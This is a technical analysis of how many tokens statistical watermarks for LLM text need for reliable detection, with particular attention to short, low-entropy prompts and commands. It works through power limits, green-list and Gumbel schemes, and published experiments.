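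In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) tested a detector that takes the best score among all user keys and compares it with one threshold. On the same chat model, the false-positive rate rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. They also proved an upper bound on this rate that rises with the number of keys and, for a sufficiently high threshold, falls exponentially with the length of the text, so the bound is highest for short texts checked against many keys.

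Fu and Russell chose each threshold by searching for good settings on 500 development samples without capping the false-positive rate, so those percentages don't show what a tester with a fixed false-positive rate would see. If they had kept the 20-key threshold for 2,000 independent keys, they would have flagged nearly every unmarked text. Retuning the threshold kept the false-positive rate below 30%, but the share of texts correctly classified as marked or unmarked fell from 87.7% to 82.4%.

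Their remedy splits the tokens into two groups with a hash of the preceding tokens. One group carries a general watermark under a key common to all users, and the other carries the user's identity. The detector first tests the general watermark, so the number of users no longer inflates that test's false-positive rate. A hybrid version flags a text only if both groups pass their thresholds. Its false-positive rate was 17.3% with 20 keys and 9.5% with 2,000, though it did not fall steadily between them. Even 9.5% is far too high for a prompt filter, and the split leaves fewer tokens for each test, which is a problem for short prompts because they have few tokens to begin with.

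*TextSeal* avoids the correction in a different way. Its generator switches at random between two keys within the same text, and its detector adds the two scores at each token to form a single test. This is more powerful than running two tests and dividing the threshold, because both keys contribute signal. Adding scores does not help with keys from rival providers, because a prompt from one model carries only that provider's watermark and the other scores would add only noise.

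A tester who queries several companies' detectors therefore has to divide the threshold among them, which is possible only if the detectors return p-values. If five detectors each give only a yes or no at a 1% false-positive rate, a human-written prompt has almost a 5% chance of at least one "yes", and the tester cannot make the verdicts stricter.

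## How much freedom of wording a prompt contains

Even with a single key and an exact threshold, the detection power of any distortion-free watermark has an upper limit, which depends on how many ways the model could have worded the text and how likely each wording was. A tester who knows these probabilities can calculate this limit without choosing a particular scheme.

### The limit on detection power

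Let P(x) be the probability that the model answers a given request with exactly the text x, and let α be the highest false-positive rate the tester accepts. For every fixed text an unmarked author might write, at most a fraction α of all possible keys may cause the test to flag it. Exact p-values give this guarantee.

Power is the probability that the model writes some text and the test then flags it. It is therefore a sum over all possible texts, in which the term for x is the probability that the model writes x and the test flags it. That term cannot exceed P(x), because a distortion-free watermark leaves the probability of x unchanged on average over keys. It cannot exceed α either, because no more than a share α of the keys flag x. Adding up the smaller of the two values for every text gives the limit:

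power ≤ Σₓ min(P(x), α)

If a model has N equally likely wordings, a test with false-positive rate α can detect at most a fraction N × α of marked texts, or all of them once N × α reaches 1. With eight wordings and a 1% false-positive rate, the limit is 8%. Detecting every marked text requires at least 100 wordings (6.6 bits of entropy) at a 1% false-positive rate, and at least a million (20 bits) at a rate of one in a million.

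| What the model could have written | Highest power at 1% | Highest power at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One wording only | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Eight equally likely wordings | 8% | 0.0008% |
| One wording with 90% probability, the rest spread very thinly | 11% | 10% |
| 20 tokens, each a 90/10 choice | 82% | 3% |
| 100 equally likely wordings | 100% | 0.01% |
| A million equally likely wordings | 100% | 100% |

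The number of wordings in the even-choice text doubles with each token, so the limit reaches 100% after 7 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate and after 20 tokens at a one-in-a-million rate. The one-in-four text takes 28 and 80 tokens at the same two rates. The baby watermark needs about 115 and 480 tokens of the one-in-four text to catch half of the marked samples. All counts are of scored tokens.

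The limit depends on how likely each wording is, not only on the total entropy. Twenty 90/10 choices contain 9.4 bits, more than the 6.6 bits of 100 equally likely wordings, but their limit at a 1% false-positive rate is 82%, compared with 100% for the equal wordings. The most likely of the 90/10 texts has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, but can contribute only one percentage point to the power. The limit reaches 100% only when no single wording is more likely than α. With 90/10 choices, this takes 44 tokens at 1% and 132 at one in a million. If a model gives the same command half the time and otherwise picks evenly from a million alternatives, its answers have 11 bits of entropy, but no test at 1% can detect more than 51% of them.

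### Why "git status" is undecidable

Suppose someone asks a model how to see which files have changed in a project managed with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The model will nearly always answer "git status", and a person who knows Git types the same ten characters.

Each key makes a watermarked model write some wordings more often than usual and others less often. A text is evidence of the watermark only to the extent that the key made it more likely. If the model writes "git status" 90% of the time on average over keys, a key can raise this to at most 100%, which makes the command at most 1.11 times as likely. In general, a key can make a text x at most 1/P(x) times as likely, where P(x) is the text's average probability over keys.

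This factor also limits what a tester can learn from a flag. If 5% of the copies of "git status" normally come from the marked model, a flag can raise that share to at most 5.5%. For a wording that the model chooses once in a thousand answers, a flag could raise the same 5% to 98%. The limit holds for any score or sampling rule, so a better one cannot help with "git status".

A watermark can exceed the limit by distorting the model's probabilities, but each percentage point of probability it moves from some texts to others adds at most one percentage point of power (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*). If an unmarked model always answers "git status", a watermark with 50% power at a 1% false-positive rate would have to make the model write something else at least 49% of the time. A variant such as "git status -s" might still serve the user,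 but many other substitutes would be wrong.

### What a watermark needs to reach the limit

Huang and colleagues derived the limit and described a watermark that reaches it. In *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same formula by optimising the generator and detector together.

The 2026 paper by He and colleagues includes an example small enough to work through. A model writes a single token, which is a, b or c with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 1/4. The limit on power is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6, or two thirds. The key supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the generator uses it as follows:

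- Up to 1/4, it writes a.
- From 1/4 to 1/2, it writes b.
- From 1/2 to 2/3, it writes c.
- Above 2/3, it writes a three times out of four and b otherwise, which restores the original probabilities.

The detector flags a token only if the random number lies in that token's interval and is no greater than 2/3. It therefore catches two thirds of marked texts, as the limit allows, and flags any fixed unmarked token at most a quarter of the time. Low-entropy text, such as a celebrity's name, often falls into the last interval and escapes detection.

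This detector needs the model's probabilities, which depend on the request, to locate the intervals. Huang and colleagues also analysed a detector that has only the text and the key. In their design, the key selects a random share α of all possible texts, and the generator favours wordings from that selection. The watermark fails only when none of the model's possible wordings is in the selection. If the model has N equally likely wordings, the chance of this is about (1 − α)ᴺ.

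Short commands lose very little power. With eight wordings at a 1% false-positive rate, the power is 7.7% instead of 8%. With 100 wordings, it is 63% instead of 100%, which is close to the largest loss Huang and colleagues found possible, about 37 percentage points. The gap closes quickly as the number of wordings grows further. A power of 99% requires about 460 wordings, so the even-choice text needs 9 tokens instead of 7. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, it needs 23 instead of 20.

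These designs are hard to use in practice because they treat the whole text as one unit, while a language model chooses one token at a time. Ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences, far too many to assign individually to intervals or selections. He and colleagues (2024) note two further obstacles: the optimal design fixes the length in advance, and the theory assumes that the detector can recover all the random values the generator used. A whole-text watermark would also suit pasted prompts poorly, because a user who copies 60 tokens from a 350-token reply gives the detector a different text from the one the generator marked.

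DAWA, a practical alternative, works token by token. During detection, a smaller language model estimates the original model's probabilities from the text alone. In one trial, Llama2-7B stood in for Llama2-13B on 200-token answers to questions. At a 1% false-positive rate, DAWA detected 99.7% of marked texts, against 99.1% for the Gumbel scheme and 97.4% for the green-list scheme. All three rates are so close to 100% at this length that the trial cannot show how much DAWA would improve detection on a 30-token prompt.

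### How the required length grows as entropy falls

For texts made of many similar tokens, the theoretical minimum length that Huang and colleagues derived also depends on the error rates. If h is again the entropy per token and β is the share of marked texts that the tester is willing to miss, the minimum is proportional to

(1/h) × ln(1/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))

The first two factors follow from the limit. Suppose each token has a small probability q of differing from the most likely token. The most likely text of T tokens then has probability (1 − q)ᵀ, which falls below α after about ln(1/α)/q tokens. The entropy per token, h, is roughly q × ln(1/q), so q is roughly h/ln(1/h), and the number of tokens needed is roughly (1/h) × ln(1/h) × ln(1/α).

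At q = 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats per token, and the probability of the most likely text falls below 1% after 44 tokens. At q = 1%, the entropy is 0.056 nats per token, about a sixth as much, and reaching the same probability takes 459 tokens, about ten times as many. Under the 1/h² rule of earlier watermarks, it would take about 34 times as many.

The formula does not give a token count for a prompt because it leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified. It also assumes that every token comes independently from the same distribution, but in real text the freedom of word choice changes from one word to the next.

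*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) keeps Aaronson's way of generating text and changes only the score used in the test. The test needs neither the model nor the request. For tokens with two options, the length it needs grows in proportion to 1/q for small q, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is nearly the same rate as the theoretical minimum. Some of the gap between practice and theory therefore comes from the scoring, not the watermark itself. However, the constants in the proof are too loose to show how much the new score would help on short prompts.

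### How open model-written text is in practice

How much freedom a model has in wording a prompt depends on the user's request as well as on the words themselves. If the user asks the model to repeat the sentence "Summarise the report in three bullet points", the answer has almost no entropy. If the user asks for a good prompt for summarising reports, the same sentence may be one of hundreds the model could have produced. A tester who sees only the sentence cannot tell which request produced it.

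A tester who has access to the model and the request can estimate the entropy by sampling. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) generated four unmarked answers to each request. They averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over the four answers at each of the first 100 positions, then added up the averages. They also criticise a common shortcut in AI-text detection, that of calculating a text's probability as if the request had been empty. The correct value would be an average over all the requests that might have led to the text.

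Bahri and Wieting compared requests that leave little freedom, such as "Where is Mount Whitney?", with open-ended ones, such as a request for a dreamy haiku about a hiking trail. In their tests on 100-token answers from Gemma-7B-instruct, watermark detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate for the fifth of requests with the least entropy than for the fifth with the most. The difference would probably be larger for answers that are naturally short, because they made the model write at least 250 tokens even when a question had a one-line answer. They also left out requests in their instruction dataset whose human-written answers were shorter than 50 tokens.

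Combining the watermark score with a classifier trained to recognise the style of AI text raised accuracy on the least open-ended fifth of requests from 75% to over 95%. This is consistent with the limit on power because a style classifier doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate for every possible text. It may repeatedly flag someone whose writing resembles a model's, whatever the watermark key. It is also unlikely to detect any style in a two-word command.

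#### Instruction tuning

Models used to write prompts have usually been trained further to follow instructions, which tends to make their answers more uniform. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 by their branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible options at each token. It equals eʰ, where h is the average entropy in nats per token. The branching factor is 2 for the even-choice text and 1.19 for the one-in-four text. At a factor of 1.2, a text needs about 25 tokens to offer as much choice as 100 equally likely wordings.

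*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, reports that base models start with a wide range of possible outputs, whereas tuned models concentrate their probability sharply in the early part of the answer. Making a model reason step by step extends the effect to later positions. The early concentration makes watermarks especially hard to detect in short prompts, which may consist entirely of early tokens. Experiments where a base model continues a news article are therefore likely to overstate how well a test would work on a short prompt written by a chatbot.

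#### Temperature

A lower temperature also reduces the freedom of wording. If each token is a 75/25 choice at a temperature of 1, the probability of the most likely wording falls below 1% after 17 tokens. That drop takes 44 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, where each choice becomes 90/10, and 11 tokens at a temperature of 2.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trial on Llama2-7B-chat, where detection took more tokens at lower temperatures. Their own watermark needed 15 tokens at a temperature of 1, 24 at 0.7 and about 60 at 0.3. Aaronson's scheme, whose detector works without the model or the request, needed 93 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 890 at 0.3.

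#### Forced tokens

A filter that skips forced tokens helps less on real text than on the one-in-four text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested such a filter on 100 texts by Charles Dickens that a language model had rephrased. Filtering clearly helped in only some configurations, and the gain never exceeded 20%. One likely reason is that most real tokens are neither fully forced nor fully open, so the filter also removes some signal.

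*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses grammar to estimate where the model had several plausible tokens to choose from, so its detector does not need a language model. After "a quiet", for example, an English sentence almost always continues with a noun, so the method treats the next position as offering little choice. But the model can still choose among many nouns, so grammar is only a rough guide to the entropy of the next token. No method of selecting tokens can raise the limit set by the number of possible wordings, because it adds no new ones.

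#### Code and commands

Program code often leaves a model so little choice of tokens that researchers have designed separate watermarks for it. One of them, SWEET, applies a green list only where the model's entropy exceeds a threshold. Its detector has to calculate the same entropies, so it needs a language model as well as the key.

Bahri and Wieting's instruction dataset covered brainstorming, creative writing, general questions and summaries, so their results are weak evidence about terminal commands. If a user asks for a command that deletes log files older than a week, a model might answer "find . -name '*.log' -mtime +7 -delete". It could have named a different folder, used other quotation marks, reordered the options, restricted the search to ordinary files or deleted the files in another way. A rough estimate treats these as five independent choices between two options, which gives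 32 possible commands. If the model takes its preferred option 80% of the time in each choice, the most likely command has a probability of 33%.

The total entropy is 3.6 bits. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector could catch at most about 22% of these commands with any distortion-free watermark. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.003%, or about one marked command in 31,000.

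## Counting tokens for the green-list scheme

The green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues distorts the model's probabilities, so it could in principle exceed the limit on detection power. However, it usually needs far more text than the limit implies. The number of tokens needed is easy to calculate because every scored token is either green or red.

### Colouring and counting

The provider chooses two settings: the green share g, which is the fraction of the vocabulary that the watermark favours at each step, and the boost d. For every token, the generator then does the following:

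1. It computes the logits for the next token as usual.
2. It hashes the preceding token or tokens with the key and seeds a random number generator with the result.
3. It splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share g of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds d to the logit of every green token.
5. It applies the softmax and draws the next token from the new probabilities.

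Adding d to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by eᵈ, which is about 7.4 when d is 2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues hash only the preceding token in their experiments, so a ten-token command has nine scored tokens. It would have six with a four-token window.

The detector repeats steps 2 and 3 at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (green count − gT) / √(T g(1 − g))

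In unmarked text, a share g of the tokens is green by chance, so z has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The formula does not include the boost, so a provider can use one boost for prose and another for code without changing the detector.

A detector that knows only each token's colour can do little better than count green tokens. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) compares alternative tests for other watermarks but leaves out the green-list scheme, because with only two possible values per token those tests reduce to the green count.

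In the hard version of the scheme, the generator never writes a red token. If half the vocabulary is green, 16 tokens are enough to reach z = 4, whatever the text is about, and an unmarked text of that length has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely green. But it also stops the model from writing necessary words. For example, about half of all keys would make "status" red after "git".

The soft version's boost is finite, so it leaves forced tokens alone and mainly affects open choices, but it still distorts the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "status" a probability of 90% and one alternative 10%, with g = 0.5 and d = 2. When both words have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. When only "status" is green, its probability rises to 98.5%, but when only the alternative is green, it falls to 55%. The fall is much larger than the rise, so "status" appears 83% of the time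 on average over keys, instead of 90%.

### The length formula

Let p be the share of green tokens in marked text. An unmarked text of T tokens has gT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(T g(1 − g)). The tester sets the threshold zₐ standard deviations above that average, where zₐ is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. A marked text has pT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(T p(1 − p)). To catch 90% of marked texts, this average must lie z_b = 1.28 of its own standard deviations above the threshold:

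pT − z_b √(T p(1 − p)) = gT + zₐ √(T g(1 − g))

Dividing by √T and solving for T gives

T = [(zₐ √(g(1 − g)) + z_b √(p(1 − p))) / (p − g)]²

When the green list contains half the vocabulary and 80% of the tokens in watermarked text are green, the test needs about 32 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate and 93 at a rate of one in a million. If only 60% are green, it needs 321 and 903 tokens, respectively. The text has to be roughly ten times as long because the excess of green tokens over chance is a third as large.

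The formula relies on the normal approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids it by colouring each token independently with probability g, which makes the green count of unmarked text exactly binomial. Fixing the size of the green list instead barely changes the p-values if the vocabulary is much larger than the text.

Under the binomial distribution, 1.003% of unmarked 32-token texts have at least 23 green tokens, which is just over the 1% limit. The tester must therefore require 24, which lowers the power at an 80% green rate from 91% to 83%. Reaching 90% power without exceeding the 1% limit takes 35 tokens. The approximation is accurate for the 93-token text, where the exact test requires 70 green tokens and still detects about 90% of marked texts.

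### The even-choice and one-in-four texts

In the even-choice text, the two options are both green a quarter of the time and both red a quarter of the time, and the watermark has no effect in either case. In the remaining half, one option is green and the other red, and a boost of 2 makes the model pick the green one 88% of the time. The green rate is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.69, so detection needs about 85 tokens at a 1% false-positive rate.

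In the one-in-four text, the forced tokens are green only by chance and lower the green rate to 0.548. The test then needs about 1,430 tokens. The table gives the text lengths needed for 90% power with g = 0.5 and d = 2.

| Marked text | Green rate | Tokens needed at 1% | Tokens needed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many equally likely options for every token | 88% | 17 | 54 |
| Even-choice text | 69% | 85 | 243 |
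| A 90/10 choice for every token | 61% | 269 | 758 |
| One-in-four text | 55% | 1,430 | 4,010 |
| One-in-four text, scoring only the open tokens | 69% | 340 | 970 |

A detector that could ignore the forced tokens would need only 85 open ones, or 340 tokens of the one-in-four text. To identify the forced tokens, it would need a measure of the model's certainty at each position. The key reveals only the tokens' colours, so measuring certainty also requires the model or a good substitute for it, and ideally the user's original request.

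A ten-token command is much shorter than all these lengths. With a half-sized green list and a four-token window, no tester can flag it at a 1% false-positive rate, because only six tokens are scored and the p-value is 1/64 (about 1.6%) even if all six are green. With a one-token window, all nine scored tokens must be green for the command to be flagged, which happens in only 3.6% of watermarked commands of the even-choice kind.

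Increasing the boost cannot reduce the required length below about 47 tokens for the even-choice text. Both options are red a quarter of the time, so the green rate cannot exceed 75%. The best distortion-free watermark would need 7 to 9 tokens.

### Spike entropy

To predict the green rate of real text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define a measure called spike entropy. For a token choice with probabilities pₖ, it is

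S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m pₖ), where m = (1 − g)(eᵈ − 1) / (1 + (eᵈ − 1)g)

The denominator reduces the contribution of likely tokens, so the spike entropy S is low when one token dominates. With g = 0.5 and d = 2, m is 0.76, and S is 0.57 for a forced token, 0.72 for an even choice between two tokens, and almost 1 when the probability is spread over thousands of tokens.

They prove that a marked text of T tokens with average spike entropy S has an expected green count of at least

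T × S × g eᵈ / (1 + (eᵈ − 1)g)

The last factor is 0.88 at these settings. The bound gives a green rate of 0.50 for a forced token, which is exact, and 0.64 for the even-choice text, which is below the true value of 0.69. A tester who relied on the bound would therefore plan for about 166 tokens of even-choice text instead of 85.

*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) found a similar relationship between entropy and the share of green tokens in three distortion-free watermarks, including SynthID. In all three, the share was close to chance when the model had little choice.

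### The 200-token experiment

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme by having OPT-1.3B, a small language model, continue news articles at a temperature of 0.7. They generated about 500 continuations of roughly 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary green and a boost of 2. At a threshold of z = 4, a 200-token text must have more than 128 green tokens to be flagged as watermarked.

The average spike entropy was 0.807, so the theorem predicted at least 142 green tokens per text. The actual average was 159.5, or 80%, so these continuations were considerably more open than the even-choice text. The test detected 98.4% of them, but only 76.7% when the boost was 1.

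The test detected all 375 texts above the lowest quarter of spike entropy and missed about 6% of the texts in that quarter. One missed text reproduced a passage from a sports article almost word for word. Another was an ice hockey report that followed a fixed template of scores, dates and times. Model-written prompts that reuse stock phrases or a set layout are likely to cause the same problem.

At a green rate of 80%, the average score falls to z = 4 at about 45 tokens, where the test would miss roughly half of the marked texts. The 98.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to detection in a prompt of a few dozen tokens, even one as open-ended as these news continuations.

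### Where "as few as 25 tokens" comes from

The introduction to the 2023 paper gives the 25-token figure without a green share, a boost or an error rate. The length formula produces the same figure under very favourable conditions: a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the boost is 2, the threshold is z = 4 and every token has many equally likely options. Under these conditions, 71% of marked tokens are green, and the test reaches 90% power at 25 tokens.

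Even then, the nominal error rate is too low. A 25-token text passes z = 4 if it has at least 15 green tokens, which happens in about 2 unmarked texts in 10,000, seven times the rate of 3 in 100,000 that the normal curve predicts. To keep to the lower rate, the tester must require 17 green tokens, which reduces the power from 92% to 72%. Restoring the power to 90% requires a text of about 30 tokens.

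The required length depends far more on how open the text is. With the same settings and threshold, the even-choice text needs about 270 tokens and the one-in-four text about 4,200. The smaller green list is a drawback for these texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, reducing the green share from a half to a quarter cuts the required length from 17 tokens to 12 when there are many options, but raises it from 85 to 131 when the choice is split evenly between two tokens. With the smaller list, both of those tokens are red more than half the time.

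The experiments closest to 25 tokens in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' paper use these favourable settings or a different way of generating text. Their opening example is a 36-token answer from OPT-6.7B with 28 green tokens, when 9 would be expected by chance. They report a p-value of 6 in 100 trillion. The exact binomial value is about 5 in 100 billion, which is nearly 800 times as high but still overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

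They also report an average z above 5 at 35 tokens with beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps those with the best overall scores. The boost counts towards that score, so beam search finds wordings with unusually many green tokens. Because the reported z is an average, individual 35-token texts may still fail the test.

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) found that detection power for the green-list scheme levelled off by about 28 tokens. For comparison, with a green list containing half the vocabulary, reaching even 90% power at that length and a 1% false-positive rate takes a green rate of about 81%. Tracing a text to its source needed more tokens as the number of possible sources grew, with half of the attributions correct at 16 tokens for 256 sources and at 61 tokens for about 270 million.

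### Skipping or weighting the forced tokens

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced SWEET, the code watermark that skips low-entropy tokens. In the paper's three sets of Python problems, human-written solutions averaged only 57 tokens. SWEET's detector selects the tokens to score without using the watermark key, so the selection does not make the scored tokens in unmarked text more likely to be green.

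Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with StarCoder, a code-generation model. They tuned SWEET and the ordinary green-list scheme separately for the best detection that reduced the share of correct programs by no more than about 10%. The detection rates below are for a false-positive rate under 5%.

| Problem set | Ordinary green list | SWEET |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 40% | 84% |
| MBPP | 18% | 59% |
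| DS-1000 | 15% | 38% |

If the scores follow a normal curve, the ordinary scheme would need roughly 3.5 to 7 times as much text to match SWEET. This conversion is rough, and some of the gain may come from the separate tuning, but it agrees with the one-in-four text, where ignoring the forced tokens cuts the required length by a factor of about four. Ordinary prose usually has fewer forced tokens than code, so ignoring them helps less.

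Lee and colleagues report that SWEET still worked well when the detector lacked the original programming problem, as it would with a pasted prompt, and when a smaller model replaced StarCoder. But running a model on every text takes much more computation than counting green tokens.

The z-score depends on the choice of threshold. In an example program from Lee and colleagues, it was highest at a moderate threshold and fell when a stricter one left too few tokens. *Invisible Entropy* (2025), a later study of low-entropy watermarking, reports results for thresholds from 0.3 to 1.2. If these are in nats, a threshold of 0.9 would exclude every choice between two tokens, even when both are equally likely.

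*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) proposes a gradual alternative called EWD, which gives more weight to tokens with higher spike entropy. In a text where half the tokens are even choices and half are 90/10 choices, scoring only the even choices would increase the required length by about a quarter, because the 90/10 choices also carry some signal. Weighting each token by its expected excess of green would reduce the required length by about 7%. Weighting therefore avoids the main risk of a threshold but adds little when most tokens are moderately open. Neither method helps much with a short command that has only five or six open choices.

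### Instruction-tuned models

Bahri and Wieting also tested the green-list scheme on 100-token answers from two instruction-tuned models, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, a four-token window and a temperature of 1. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of marked and human-written texts, so guessing would score 50%. With a boost of 0.5, accuracy was only 58% for Gemma-7B-instruct and 61% for Mistral-7B-instruct.

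Accuracy can be converted into approximate power if the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal curves of equal width. For example, an accuracy of 80.6% means that the two averages are 1.73 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average, so only about 27% of marked answers exceed it. The last two columns below are estimated this way.

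| Model | Boost | Accuracy at 100 tokens | Power at 1% false positives | Tokens needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-instruct | 2 | 80.6% | 27% | 440 |
| Gemma-7B-instruct | 3 | 90.2% | 60% | 195 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 2 | 87.8% | 50% | 240 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 3 | 95.8% | 87% | 110 |

These lengths are probably too low, because some answers are more predictable than others and the most predictable ones would need many more tokens. However, Fernandez and colleagues detected 44% of Guanaco-7b's replies with a boost of 2 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which converts to only about 115 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1%. A tester who knows the scheme and the boost but not the model could therefore misjudge the required length by a factor of four.

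*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) tested much shorter texts, using news continuations of 4 to 20 tokens from LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Its green list was the same at every position and contained a quarter of the vocabulary, with a boost of 2. At these lengths, the green-list test gave weaker evidence than a watermark that uses Aaronson's sampling rule with a repeating sequence of keys.

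### What a larger boost costs

The simplest way to detect shorter texts is to increase the boost, but this makes the model choose unlikely words more often. The table shows both effects for a green list containing half the vocabulary. The second column gives the number of tokens of even-choice text needed for 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate. The other two columns show what happens to a token that the unwatermarked model would choose 90% of the time over a single alternative.

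| Boost | Tokens needed | Average probability of the 90% token | Its probability when only the alternative is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 88% | 77% |
| 2 | 85 | 83% | 55% |
| 3 | 59 | 78% | 31% |
| 5 | 49 | 71% | 6% |

Raising the boost from 1 to 2 cuts the number of tokens needed by almost two thirds. Raising it from 3 to 5 reduces the number by only ten, but the model then almost never picks its preferred word when that word is red and the alternative is green.

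When the watermark steers the model away from a token, the replacement may be a harmless synonym in ordinary prose, but in code it can break the program. Lee and colleagues give an example of a function in which the correct next token was "sum", but the watermark put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, and the model wrote "mean". Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. When they made the ordinary green-list watermark strong enough to detect 65% of the solutions, the success rate fell to 25.3%. On DS-1000, a watermark that allowed 79% of the solutions to be detected cut the success rate from 26.3% to 8.6%.

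Bahri and Wieting's results also show the distortion indirectly. They trained a classifier on the style of unmarked Gemma answers, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% at a boost of 0.5 to 82.2% at a boost of 3, evidently because the stronger watermark moved the answers away from the model's usual style.

Beam search can strengthen the watermark with less loss of quality. With eight candidates, Kirchenbauer and colleagues obtained much higher z-scores with almost no increase in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. But the generator has to compute several continuations at once, and beam search cannot find a wording with more green-list tokens for a command that has only one correct form.

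## Counting tokens for the Gumbel scheme

Boosting green-list tokens more strongly makes shorter texts detectable but worsens the wording. The Gumbel scheme avoids this trade-off because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random draw. It also gives the detector finer evidence, since each token yields a number between 0 and 1 instead of a green or red label.

Aaronson never published a paper about the scheme. He presented it in talks, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it at OpenAI. Aaronson recalls that by the time he tried to write a paper, other researchers had absorbed the idea and moved on. A reader of his 2026 blog post reported that vLLM, a program for running language models, now offers the scheme as a setting.

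### How the key picks a token

At each step, the generator does the following:

1. It computes the probability p of every token in the vocabulary as usual.
2. It hashes the key with the preceding few tokens. Lattimore gives three as an example, and Li and colleagues give five.
3. From the hash, it derives a pseudorandom number U between 0 and 1 for every token.
4. It raises each U to the power 1/p and writes the token with the largest result.

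Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 75% and "grey" 25%, and the key gives them U values of 0.80 and 0.95. "Overcast" then scores 0.80 to the power 1.33, or 0.74, and "grey" scores 0.95 to the power 4, or 0.81, so the generator writes "grey". If the U for "grey" had been 0.90, its score would have been only 0.66, and the generator would have written "overcast". The generator picks an unlikely token only when its U is high, and the detector looks for these high values.

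The rule preserves the model's probabilities. Each result can be converted into a waiting time, −ln(U)/p, with the largest result giving the shortest wait. A token waits longer than t if its U is below e^(−pt), which has probability e^(−pt). This is an exponential waiting time with rate p, so in any brief instant, a token that is still waiting finishes with a probability proportional to p. The chance that a given token finishes first is therefore its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the model's probabilities, which add up to one, so that chance is exactly p.

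Li and colleagues consider rules that compute a value for each token from its own p and U and pick the token with the highest value. They prove that if such a rule preserves the model's probabilities and still works when two tokens are merged into one, it must rank the tokens exactly as U^(1/p) does.

### The score and its signal

The detector recomputes U for each token in the text and adds up the scores −ln(1 − U). A token with a U of 0.5 scores 0.69, and "grey", with a U of 0.95, scores 3.0. In unmarked text, each score follows an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1, so the total follows the gamma distribution introduced earlier.

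In marked text, the score depends on the probability p of the chosen token. The shortest waiting time is exponential with rate 1 whichever token wins, so the winning value U^(1/p) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the chosen token had a probability of one half, its U therefore has the same distribution as the larger of two independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. For a probability of one quarter, it has the distribution of the largest of four.

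The average score follows from this. When 1/p is a whole number n, the score behaves like the longest of n independent exponential waits. The first of them ends after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last one takes a further 1. The expected score is therefore the harmonic number

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For other values of p, the expected score is the generalised harmonic number H(1/p). A forced token (p = 1) has an expected score of H(1) = 1, the same as in unmarked text. The expected score is 1.07 for a chosen token with a probability of 90%, 1.5 at 50%, 2.93 at 10% and 5.19 at 1%. For small p, it is close to ln(1/p) + 0.577, where 0.577 is the rounded Euler–Mascheroni constant.

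The total score also has a lower bound in terms of entropy. H(x) is never below 1 + 0.645 ln x when x is at least 1, where 0.645 stands for π²/6 − 1. Averaging over all the tokens the model might choose turns ln(1/p) into the entropy, so

expected total score ≥ T + 0.645 × total entropy in nats

For the even-choice text, the bound gives an average of 1.45 per token, but the true value is 1.5. A tester who used the bound to plan would allow about a quarter more text than necessary.

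### Token counts

In the even-choice text, the score of a marked token has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. The length formula from the green-list scheme applies again, with these values and those of unmarked text. For 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate, it gives

T = [(2.33 + 1.28 × √1.25) / 0.5]² ≈ 57

This normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of tokens needed. At 57 tokens, its threshold would wrongly flag about 1.5% of unmarked texts instead of 1%. With the gamma threshold and the skewed distribution of the marked scores, the text needs 62 tokens. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the requirement rises from 154 tokens to 181.

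The table gives the lengths for 90% power after this correction.

| Marked text | Average score per token | Tokens needed at 1% | Tokens needed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally likely options for every token | 5.19 | 2 | 6 |
| Even-choice text | 1.50 | 62 | 181 |
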